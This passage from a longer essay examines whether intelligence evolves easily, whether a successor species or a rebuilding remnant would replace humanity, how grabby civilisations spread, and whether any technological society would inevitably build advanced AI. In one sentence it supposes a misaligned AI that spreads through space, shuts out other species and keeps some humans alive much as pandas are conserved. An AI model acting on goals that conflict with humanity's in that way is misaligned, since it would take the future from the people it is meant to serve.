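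The best known of SSA's own uncomfortable consequences is the doomsday argument, which uses your place in the order of human births to predict how many people will ever live. Brewer and colleagues put the number of people born so far at around 50 billion. A random person is 100 times more likely to have your exact place in the order if 100 billion people ever live than if 10 trillion do. So SSA favours the smaller total, and with it an earlier end for humanity, by 100 to 1 before we consider any actual dangers. SIA cancels this effect exactly, which is one reason people proposed it.

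### Evidence that survives the bias

Anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption (SIA) has to look for evidence that we were not bound to see. We were bound to find that our own ancestors had evolved every important innovation that led to us, including nerve cells and complex cells, however unlikely those were. The physicist Don Page makes this point in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007). He says we can argue that an evolutionary step is probable only if it happened outside our own ancestral line, and then only for a random planet that has reached the point where the other line branched from ours. He suggests looking at octopuses.

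Echolocation is a simple example, because humans could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins. Suppose we at first think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first, which gives it a probability of about 99%.

They apply the same reasoning to clever animals. Our existence did not require the other descendants of the ancestor we share with octopuses to become good at solving problems. The abilities of octopuses and crows are therefore evidence that evolution can produce good problem solvers from such an ancestor without extraordinary luck.

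This evidence is limited because crows and octopuses may solve problems in ways that evolution could not easily extend to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare such animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. These animals also all evolved on Earth, so if its geology or the layout of the Solar System was unusually favourable, they all benefited.

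Our late arrival is also some evidence that intelligence does not evolve very easily, as Carter argued. This would not follow if something held evolution back, such as the lack of oxygen that Mills and colleagues propose.

Timing is also evidence against a long run of luck in our recent past. In the hard-steps model, improbable steps tend to be widely spaced on planets where intelligence evolves. With five such steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that the last two came within 6 million years of each other is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there has been at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though it could be the step that made us human.

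A simple model from Brewer and colleagues supports Hanson's point that life's early start on Earth is only weak evidence that life begins easily. If life began half a billion years after Earth formed, their formula favours a rate of about two origins per billion years over an extremely low rate by only about 3 to 1. Including our own appearance within the first 4.5 billion years of a 10-billion-year window raises the ratio to about 7 to 1. That is still too weak to persuade someone with good reason to think the origin of life was a fluke.

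### Three ways to read the evidence

Shulman's slides end with three possibilities that all fit the evidence from animals and from timing.

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, at least from an animal like the flatworm-like ancestor that we share with octopuses.
- Evolution easily produces animals as clever as crows, octopuses and monkeys, but the step from there to humans is a hard one.
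- The common ancestor's nervous system was itself the lucky part, because its design happened to be easy for evolution to extend.

Cleverness may have evolved repeatedly on Earth because octopuses, crows and humans all inherited a nervous system that, by luck, could develop much further. Most planets with animals might have nervous systems that work well enough for worms but can't develop in this way. In that case, cleverness would evolve almost nowhere else, and we could never discover this by counting the clever lineages on Earth.

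We might not be able to tell from the dates of evolutionary steps how unlikely advanced intelligence was. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, and whichever design comes first takes over the available niches. If most designs cannot lead to advanced intelligence, few planets produce civilisations, but those that do have no long delay in their history. We could not identify this obstacle with the hard-steps model, which covers only steps that take a long time.

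If the hard part was an early nervous system, AI engineers may be able to avoid it by studying and copying existing nervous systems. But a copy might leave out whatever made the original special. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but could still have small errors that matter. If the hard part was the step from apes to humans, copying simpler animals would not help with it.

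### How far the conclusion goes

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether human evolution can still be evidence that AI is feasible, even though we were bound to find that intelligence had evolved. Their answer depends on whether we use SIA or SSA. SIA strongly supports the premise that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. SSA gives "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support", because the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. They say that if we reject SIA, the data remain consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

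The abstract became more cautious before publication. In an earlier version, posted on the forum LessWrong under the title *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, it said that the evolutionary argument "emerges largely intact". The published abstract says only that the objection from selection effects can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on disputed questions about how observers should reason, and that the argument faces other challenges.

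*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, quotes Shulman and Bostrom's line that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". In their paper, that line is only about the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. They leave open whether and when engineers can match what evolution did.

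For anyone who rejects SIA, the conclusion still depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Shulman says the evidence from evolution should change our minds somewhat but does not overwhelmingly favour either side. Suppose, for illustration, that it favours easy evolution by 10 to 1. Someone who began 50% confident that intelligence evolves easily would end up 91% confident, while someone who began at 1% would reach only 9%.

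## If humans disappeared

The same flightless bird has evolved twice on Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean. White-throated rails flew there from Madagascar, found no predators and lost the ability to fly, so they could not escape when the sea rose over the atoll, and they died out. After the water fell, more rails flew in from Madagascar, and their descendants also became flightless. Big Think describes this case in an article on whether something like humans could evolve again, which draws on an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord.

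The rails could evolve flightlessness a second time because the flying birds they descended from still lived on Madagascar. The species that humans descend from are all extinct, and chimpanzees have been evolving separately from humans for perhaps 7 million years. Losing an ability that an animal no longer uses, such as flight, is also much easier than evolving language.

The article still calls it "the overwhelmingly safe bet" that intelligence would evolve again. The main reason to agree is the amount of time left. Small mammals that survived the asteroid evolved into humans within 66 million years. Ord estimates that complex life has about another 500 million years, which is enough for seven such periods, and a billion years would be enough for fifteen. If Conway Morris is right that intelligence is convergent, it should evolve again in one of them.

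Ord told Big Think that this is "a much smaller chance than people imagine". In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also discusses the possibility that another sapient species would evolve in our place, as City Journal's review notes, and argues that we can't count on it. Counting stretches of 66 million years assumes that the one that led to us was typical. If it was extremely lucky, fifteen more such stretches would probably produce nothing like us.

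### What survives, and how hard the steps are

If the step from apes to technological intelligence has an expected wait of 50 billion years, the chance that it happens in the next billion years is about 2%. Our ancestors took this step quickly, but that doesn't show that the step is easy, because of an observation selection effect. However unlikely the step is, any species able to study the question must have ancestors that took it.

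Mills and colleagues' environmental account leads to a very different answer. The air already has enough oxygen, so a successor would not have to wait for it, and human extinction would remove the species that may be preventing others from emerging.

The table compares the two accounts for different survivors. It assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that each remaining step takes an average of either half a billion or 50 billion years. These waits are illustrative, though complex cells may have taken roughly half a billion years to evolve once there was enough oxygen.

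| What survives | Steps still to come | Chance if each step takes 0.5 billion years on average | Chance if each step takes 50 billion years on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apes, or only small mammals and birds | Technological intelligence | 86% | 2% |
| Only single-celled life, including complex cells | Animals, technological intelligence | 59% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only bacteria and archaea | Complex cells, animals, technological intelligence | 32% | 1 in 750,000 |

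The table groups apes with small mammals and birds because something like an ape took roughly 40 million years to evolve from a small mammal last time, a small part of a billion years. This assumes that apes evolve easily. But Madagascar's primates are all still lemurs after tens of millions of years on the island, so the step to apes may also have required some luck. If so, the survival of chimpanzees and gorillas would matter more than the table suggests.

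The last two rows describe catastrophes far worse than anything people seem able to cause. A pandemic that killed every human would leave most other animals alive, and even a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill every small mammal. For realistic catastrophes, the chance of a successor depends mostly on whether the last step was hard. Someone who thinks the two accounts are equally likely would put that chance at about 44%, but this figure averages two very different estimates, so new evidence about the last step could move it a long way in either direction.

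### The candidates

Biologists can't say much about which species would take our place. Martha Reiskind, a molecular ecologist, told Live Science in *When humans are gone, what animals might evolve to have our smarts* that scientists are fairly good at short-term predictions, for example that climate change would keep pushing many species to cope with drought. But a technological successor would probably be millions of years away.

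This question also gets confused with the question of which species would become dominant. Bussiere (2016) points out in *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?* that anyone naming a successor must first define "dominant". Rats or ants might become extremely common without getting any closer to the intelligence needed to build a radio telescope.

Apes are the closest to advanced intelligence, since they mainly lack language and cumulative culture, but they might not outlive us. Chimpanzees number only in the hundreds of thousands, and a female usually has one baby about every five years, so their numbers recover slowly. They also catch many of our diseases. Ebola has killed thousands of gorillas, and a virus that killed every human might well kill the other apes.

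In Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?*, the journalist Alan Weisman favors baboons as our successors because they have the largest brains of any primate except humans and because they adapted to the savanna when Africa's forests shrank, as our ancestors did. The first reason is wrong, because a chimpanzee's brain is about twice as big as a baboon's. The second is better. Baboons are common, live on the ground and eat almost anything, so they are more likely than apes to survive a catastrophe. However, they rarely use tools in the wild and would have to evolve further than chimpanzees to reach advanced intelligence.

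Crows use tools, but their lack of hands may limit them more than their small brains do. A bird with neurons packed as densely as a raven's would need a brain of about 190 grams to have as many neurons as the human cortex. A 16-kilogram bird with a raven's ratio of brain to body weight would have a brain that size, and a few flying birds are that heavy. Neurons usually become less densely packed as brains grow, so the brain would probably have to be heavier. Even with such a brain, a crow would have to make everything with its beak and feet, and it is hard to see how it would work metal.

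Octopuses are very good at handling objects but die too young to teach their offspring. Evolution might be able to delay their death, which depends partly on one pair of small glands. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed these glands from female octopuses that were guarding their eggs, and the females stopped brooding, began eating again and lived much longer. Octopuses would also need to live in groups. They might become very clever, but they could not light a fire underwater to make metal tools.

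Elephants live for decades in close families, and their trunks can pick up a peanut or a log. As far as we know, they have nothing like language, and having only one trunk makes it harder for them to make things.

If a successor arose, it might not descend from any of these animals. A biologist who visited Earth just after the asteroid hit would have had no obvious reason to pick out the small tree-climbing mammals whose descendants include us. Over hundreds of millions of years, an animal that seems unremarkable now could have descendants with traits nobody would predict.

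### A collapse that leaves some people alive

If a few people survived, advanced intelligence would not have to evolve again. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone studying whether survivors could rebuild, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a podcast episode from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. In her written work, Rodriguez separates the chance that a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction from the chance that it would leave people stuck at a low level of technology. She describes her research on the chance of extinction as only an initial step.

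Direct extinction seems unlikely because there are so many of us. If 99.99% of people died, about 800,000 would be left. That is plenty to avoid inbreeding, provided enough lived near each other. They would also inherit the food, tools and buildings of 8 billion people, which would give them some time to learn to farm.

Any survivors couldn't wait very long to start farming again. Farmers have bred wheat to keep its grains on the stalk and maize to keep its kernels on the cob, so neither plant spreads its own seed well. Without people, both would soon disappear from most fields. Wheat seed in an ordinary barn loses much of its ability to sprout within a decade or so. If smoke or dust blocked the sunlight for several years, the survivors would have to save seed while they were starving. If they ate it all, they would need to find a seed bank or domesticate wild plants again, which took our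 ancestors thousands of years. But people domesticated plants separately in several parts of the world, so it doesn't seem to need much luck.

Knowledge would survive unevenly. Books can last for centuries if they stay dry, while most hard drives fail within decades. Reading is also a poor substitute for practice, so someone who had read about blast furnaces might need many attempts to build one that worked. Most people alive today have never made anything that a society without electricity would need. Still, knowing that germs cause disease, or that moving a magnet past a wire produces electricity, would save the survivors centuries of guessing.

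Metals would be easier to get than they were the first time, because cities contain enormous amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. Steel rusts, so this advantage would shrink if recovery took thousands of years.

Fuel is the bigger worry. The first commercial oil well in the United States, drilled in 1859, was only 21 metres deep. Much of the remaining oil lies kilometres down or under the sea, where only an industrial society can reach it. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *fruit picking as an existential risk*, suggests that each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, so each later one has a harder start, and even a single collapse might permanently prevent people from expanding into space.

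Coal is less of a problem than oil, because large deposits still lie near the surface, some in open mines that survivors could walk into. Water and wood could also replace some coal. Water wheels powered many early factories, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. A small population could do much with these sources, but they would be slower to scale up than coal, and wood takes a lot of land, so industry would probably return later and grow more gradually. Depletion alone seems unlikely to make recovery impossible, but nobody can test this, and industry has started independently only once, in Britain.

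Depletion could make rebuilding harder after each collapse. Suppose every civilisation has a 50% chance of becoming safe from collapse before it falls. If nobody ever rebuilt, the total chance of success would be 50%. If survivors always had an 80% chance of rebuilding, it would be about 83%. If that chance started at 80% but depletion halved it after each further collapse, the total would still be about 74%. On these made-up numbers, the first recovery adds more to the total than all the later ones together.

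In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes the worst case, in which a catastrophe destroys civilisation and damages the environment so badly that people can never rebuild. Humanity would then have lost most of its future without going extinct.

### Whether a successor makes up for the loss

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent whatever future generations would have achieved. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the second loss would make extinction far worse than a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. His argument is weaker if other intelligent beings would achieve much the same things.

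Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, multiplies the chance that a new intelligent species would evolve by the chance that it would then avoid its own extinction. Human extinction would improve the prospects of life from Earth only if the result were greater than humanity's own chance of survival. That is impossible if the new species would be no better than us at surviving. But such a successor would still recover part of the loss, about 44% with the even split between the two accounts above.

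Other planets might produce replacements too. Suppose r is the share of the resources humans would have used that others would use instead, and s is how well they would use them compared with us. The others would then achieve r × s of what we would have achieved, so the share lost is:

1 − r × s

If others would use 80% of the resources half as well as humans would, the loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The formula covers only the long-term future, so it leaves out the deaths of the people alive at the time, which no successor could make up for.

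### Civilisations that spread

Estimating r for the wider universe requires a model of how civilisations spread. Hanson and colleagues call civilisations "grabby" if they expand at a steady speed, visibly change the places they occupy, and prevent new civilisations like ours from appearing there. Their model needs three numbers.

One parameter in the grabby civilisations model is the power n from the hard-steps formula, here applied to whole regions of space. It sets how steeply the odds of a new grabby civilisation rise over time. The model's middle estimate for n is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. To estimate how often such civilisations appear, the model assumes that humans might soon become grabby, and that today is therefore a typical date for a grabby civilisation to start.

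Because we see no alien civilisations, Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding ones probably move at more than half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light takes 10 billion years to reach us. Its light takes only one billion, so we could see it for 9 billion years before it arrived. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 110 million years after its light. Many observers would therefore see slow expanders, while fast ones would usually arrive before anyone had seen them for long.

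With these numbers, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants also expanded, they would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If nobody left Earth, a grabby civilisation would take about twice as long to arrive here.

If a successor to humans took 500 million years to evolve on Earth, other civilisations might already have claimed much of the space that humans could have reached. Although the hard-steps view makes a second technological species on Earth unlikely, in Hanson's model it is compatible with other civilisations eventually claiming nearly all of space.

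The model's weakest point is its assumption that grabby civilisations exist. It uses the empty sky to help estimate how fast they expand, but an empty sky can't confirm that they exist. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the idea that evolution on Earth had included some hard steps, but Mills and colleagues have since published one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the speed estimate. If civilisations spread through machines that leave few visible signs, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that their speed estimate fails if occupied regions look almost the same as empty ones.

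### How large r and s might be

Estimates of r vary enormously, mainly because people disagree about how to reason. A very large universe may contain exact copies of you who face the same choice and decide the same way. If you treat yourself as choosing for all of them, crowded universes matter more, because they contain more copies. On this approach, Lukas Finnveden's 2019 estimates imply that other civilisations would use about 64% of what humans would have used. A later model closer to Hanson's raises this to about 84%.

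The result changes completely if you count only what you directly cause. Nearly empty universes then matter most, because humans have the most to gain there and nobody would replace them. On this approach, r is below 1% using Finnveden's figures and still below 50% in the more crowded model. Choosing whether to count this way resembles choosing between SIA and its rivals, and astronomy alone is unlikely to settle the question.

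| Share others would use (r) | Loss if they use it a tenth as well (s = 0.1) | Loss if half as well (s = 0.5) | Loss if equally well (s = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 64% | 94% | 68% | 36% |
| 84% | 92% | 58% | 16% |

The value of s is even harder to estimate. It would be close to 1 if all successful civilisations eventually worked out what was good and pursued it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) finds this idea implausible for humanity. An immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If different human societies could end up with very different aims, there seems to be even less reason to expect octopuses or aliens to share ours.

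Forethought also considers the view that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all others. If that were true, s could be tiny for any civilisation that missed them, but humans might miss them too, so we shouldn't assume that other civilisations' futures would be worse than ours. A kinder species could have an s above 1, while one that filled its galaxies with suffering would have a negative s, making the loss greater than 100%.

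Some people think there is an upper limit to how much value the universe can contain. Forethought discusses this mainly as a claim about how easily humanity could reach a near-best future. But if the limit exists and there are many other civilisations, they might already bring the total close to it. Human extinction would then remove very little value, even if nobody used our share of the resources.

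The formula also depends on the cause of extinction. A pandemic would leave Earth and the space around it free for whoever came next. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, might spread through space and keep out later species and aliens, in which case the relevant s would be the AI's. Forethought points out that such an AI could create a future of almost no value and still keep some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

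## The view that any technological society would build advanced AI

Technological determinists think a science-based civilisation would almost certainly build advanced AI, whether it belonged to humans, a successor species or aliens. In their view, technical possibility and competitive advantage largely determine which technologies societies adopt. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) applies Gould's image of replaying the tape to technology. He thinks a replay would produce much the same inventions in much the same order, because inventors so often reach the same idea independently.

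Some earlier determinists wrote as if technology had a will of its own. Critics replied that anyone who looks closely at how an invention came about finds only people making decisions. To be convincing, a determinist therefore has to explain why people who are free to refuse a technology would nearly all end up with it.

### How competition removes a choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later joined Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agrees with critics of determinism that technology only opens a door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

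When a technology appears, each group can use it, ignore it or ban it. Sooner or later, one group uses it to become richer or stronger. That group then puts pressure on its neighbours by underselling them, attracting their capital or threatening to invade. The neighbours either adopt the technology too or gradually lose resources to the groups that have. Nobody has to want this outcome, and most groups might prefer a world without the technology.

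Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2% a year to 4%. After 35 years it will be about twice as rich as the other, and after a century about seven times as rich.

Wars are rare, so Dafoe thinks the pressure works mostly through anticipation. Governments and firms imagine what would happen if they fell behind and act before it does, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the plane to crash. Historians who study single decisions therefore seldom notice the pressure. They find people talking about profit or national greatness and reasonably conclude that those ideas determined the decision. This reliance on anticipation also makes the theory hard to test, because a believer can attribute almost any decision to a threat that someone foresaw.

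Dafoe's modern example comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which arguably suited its preference for local democracy, until they became too expensive and the country built a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Britain began building the grid in the late 1920s, so the cost of the old system seems to have been enough to cause the change without a war.

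Dafoe's mechanism works only where there are competitors. It would be weak under a world government, or if rivals could agree to hold back and check that the others had done so. It would also be weak if defence were so much easier than attack that a country could safely fall behind. The mechanism therefore may not apply to every technological society. A planet with one secure government might still build advanced AI, perhaps to cure diseases, but not because of competition.

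### Japan and the gun

To test his theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure, and chose Japan. Guns arrived there in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. After 1600 the Tokugawa family ruled a unified country as shoguns. In the version Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours, the new rulers wanted a traditional society with the samurai at the top. They gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology.

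This way of life lasted more than two centuries. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Two of the ships were steamers, which could move against the wind. Perry left, promising to return with a bigger fleet, and came back the next year. After 15 years of turmoil, a new government took power and set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

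Dafoe concludes that Japan had a real choice, but only while stronger countries left it alone. Because it was surrounded by sea, Japan could go much longer without worrying about invasion than a country on the open plains of Asia could.

The part of the story about guns doesn't hold up well. Noel Perrin popularised it in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, which specialists in Japanese firearms received coolly. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, Howell (2009) found that guns were surprisingly common in villages. For most of the period, people thought of them as farm tools for scaring or killing crop-eating animals. From the 1840s, before Perry came, villagers increasingly saw them as weapons because they were worried about masterless samurai and other troublemakers. Enomoto, who writes about the history of arms control, also treats the shoguns' success at gun control as a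 myth.

Japan was also less cut off than the story suggests. Smith writes in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan* that foreign trade grew somewhat after the edicts of the 1630s that supposedly closed the country. In 1721 the shogun let in Chinese translations of Western books that weren't about Christianity, and by the end of the century the study of Western learning was flourishing. Smith thinks the crucial difference from Europe was that Japan had no foreign wars.

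The Japanese seem to have kept their guns and had little reason to improve them, while European states that were constantly at war with each other kept improving theirs. This fits Dafoe's mechanism at least as well as the original story did, since weapons stagnated where there was no competition. But it makes Japan a poor example of a society that gave up a useful technology and was forced to readopt it.

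Some historians also doubt that weapons and competition explain as much as determinists think. *Guns and Government* (2009) compares Europe, where gunpowder weapons developed over several centuries, with Japan, which received them fully developed. It concludes that stronger government, more than guns, transformed warfare. *Myths of military revolution* criticises the idea that military competition within Europe gave Europeans the means to conquer other continents, because their expeditions abroad lacked the defining features of the new European warfare. These objections mainly concern earlier centuries, and the difference in firepower was obvious by 1853, when American warships arrived in Japan.

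Japan also shared the world with countries that had made other choices. If the Tokugawa had ruled the whole world, there would have been no outside power to send Perry. The case is good evidence that one society can't ignore a powerful technology for long while others develop it, but much weaker evidence about what a whole civilisation would do if everyone in it were under the same rules.

### The Mechanize essay

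In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, an American start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, published an unusually strong version of determinism. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the bottom. The founders expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone now decides.

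People who hold this view argue, in part, that each invention depends on earlier ones and usually follows soon after they are in place. Their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed many of the same things separately.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that societies give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. A country can do without nuclear power because it can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but answer that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage. AI would be useful immediately in almost every kind of work,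 so they expect any country that refused it to fall far behind.

They then argue that AI will replace workers, not just assist them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job. They also say that full automation would bring medical cures and enormous wealth, so people should speed it up. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

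In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago names the founders' view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance who would be saved. Drago runs a company that builds AI for individual users, so he has a commercial interest on the other side. His best objection is that nothing could prove the view wrong. The founders first claim that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible, then narrow the claim to technologies that offer a large and quick advantage. If a society goes without an invention for centuries, they can still say that it wasn't useful enough there, or that it arrived eventually.

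To make their theory testable, determinists would have to say in advance which technologies are too useful to resist and how long a society could put off adopting them. The answer about cloning makes the theory partly testable, because it implies that countries would adopt cloning if it began to bring large, quick advantages.

Drago also points out that the AI industry grew from choices that made little commercial sense. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with donors who expected no return. Most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer.

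"Attention Is All You Need" probably did bring advanced AI closer, but "decades" is hard to support, since other researchers were working on similar networks and might have found the transformer a few years later. The founders could accept either figure, because they claim that advanced AI will arrive and say themselves that people can change the date. Drago's complaint that nobody should need to recruit for an inevitable cause therefore fails, since the founders are recruiting people to make it happen sooner.

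Drago's example of renewable energy is more of a problem for people who hold this view. Governments and investors paid for solar panels long before these could compete with coal, and the panels became cheap partly because factories made so many of them. Drago hopes that AI tools that help people do their jobs could improve in the same way, because they have more potential customers than systems that replace workers. But solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so a customer loses nothing by switching, while an employer who has to keep paying a person to use an AI tool may lose money compared with one who doesn't. If Drago's plan worked, it would affect what form advanced AI took more than whether anyone built it.

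In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit disputes the assumption that humanity will always be too disorganised to choose which technologies to pursue. He says that humanity isn't very coordinated now but has been becoming more so, and that a civilisation that could act on shared intentions could make that choice. This is a strong reply in principle, because Dafoe's mechanism depends on rivals failing to coordinate. How much it matters in practice depends on whether countries could coordinate well enough before someone builds advanced AI.

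A determinist can also reject the founders' conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean* says that the way a society produces things largely shapes what it is like, and that the British Empire was always going to break up. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. If advanced AI is coming anyway, how it arrives could matter just as much, and speeding it up leaves less time to prepare.

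The founders spend only a few sentences on why full automation would be good. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which one of them, Matthew Barnett, guessed there was a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what people need to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Mechanize has said that people could live on investments, government payments or charity. Perhaps they could, but that depends on who holds power after automation, and we can't settle it by showing that automation is inevitable.

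### When AI becomes hard to miss

Competition explains why groups would adopt AI once someone had shown that it worked. Determinists also need a reason to expect that someone would discover how to build it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that cheap computing provides one.

Gradient descent is the main method for training neural networks. A computer measures the network's errors, slightly adjusts each of the network's internal numbers in whichever direction reduces those errors, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers knew how to do this by the 1980s, but computers were too slow for the method to work as well as it could. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet for about six days on two graphics cards designed for video games. It won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

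Dafoe thinks a breakthrough like this will probably happen within a limited period. Before that period, even someone with the right idea can't afford the computing needed to show that it works. Afterward, computing is so cheap that any doctoral student can experiment, and someone is likely to find the method by accident.

If an experiment cost $100 million today and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same experiment would cost about $6 million in 10 years, $400,000 in 20 and $24,000 in 30. If each group that could afford it had a 1% chance of finding the method in any given year, the chance that they would all miss it that year would be 95% with five groups and below 1% with 500.

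This calculation assumes that the groups think independently. Real researchers read the same journals and follow the same fashions, and for much of the 1990s and 2000s most of them considered neural networks a poor bet. If 500 groups all believe that an approach is hopeless, having so many groups does little to prevent them all from missing it. But fashions change, and one group willing to pursue an unpopular approach is enough.

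In a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short delay fits Dafoe's account, but it would be stronger evidence if the computing had become available for reasons unrelated to AI. By 2020, companies were already buying Nvidia's chips for AI, and OpenAI was building larger and larger language models.

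The earlier history is stronger evidence because chip companies spent decades making computing cheaper for accounting, weather forecasting and games, and hardly any of them were trying to make neural networks possible. In 2007 Nvidia released tools for running general calculations on its graphics cards, and AlexNet appeared only five years later. A society with no interest in AI could reach the same point just by building better computers for other purposes. To avoid this, it would have to give up cheap computing or control how people used it.

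Not every technological society would build advanced AI. Making advanced chips takes extremely specialised factories and a market large enough to pay for them. A small population slowly rebuilding after a collapse might have radios and engines for centuries without cheap computers. The argument also covers only methods that work once computing is cheap enough. If advanced AI also needed an idea that routine experimenting would not reveal, researchers could miss it for a long time.

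### The cost of repeating evolution

A determinist might say that if nobody thought of a clever method, engineers in any technological society could still simulate evolution on a computer until something intelligent appeared. Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 estimate suggests that such a simulation is a very long way off.

They start with the world's insects. About 10<sup>19</sup> are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, depending on how much detail is needed. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than real time.

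The most detailed neuron models give 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, the top of the published range. The bottom, 10<sup>31</sup>, seems to be a slip, because 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at one operation per second each, run at a billion times normal speed, require 10<sup>34</sup>. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so even the published lower figure means about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations over a year.

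Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As of September 2025, this was the largest published estimate for a training run.

| | Total operations | Multiple of the largest training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run, September 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 |
| Repeating evolution, published lower end | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 600 billion |
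| Repeating evolution, lower end recalculated | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 600 trillion |
| Repeating evolution, upper end | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold every year, roughly its recent pace, it would reach the lower published figure in about 20 years. But much of that growth came from companies spending more on each run, and they could not keep multiplying their spending for two more decades.

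Engineers would not have to copy evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acts on things like immune systems, that mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring, and that intelligence is often selected against because it develops slowly or uses too much energy. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and test the simulated animals on a series of gradually harder problems. This might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, and Shulman and Bostrom see no good way to tell which. Even the easiest version would remain far out of reach with a reduction of 10<sup>5</sup>, while 10<sup>25</sup> would bring even the hardest within the size of a 2025 training run.

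The estimate covers brains but leaves out bodies and the world around them. If intelligence would evolve only in a physically realistic world, simulating that world could take far more computation than simulating the neurons. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary, because an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

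This gap is not evidence that advanced AI needs 10<sup>38</sup> operations. Language models already write working software and solve hard mathematical problems after training with a tiny fraction of that computation. Gradient descent is far more efficient than natural selection because it calculates which way to adjust every number in the network, while evolution tries random mutations. Language models also learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so developers don't have to repeat most of the evolutionary process.

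The gap weakens one argument for inevitability. A society that never found an efficient method could not count on building advanced AI by brute force, at least with computers anything like ours. Determinists therefore have to rely on the claim that people with cheap computers would find an efficient method.

### How quickly other developers catch up

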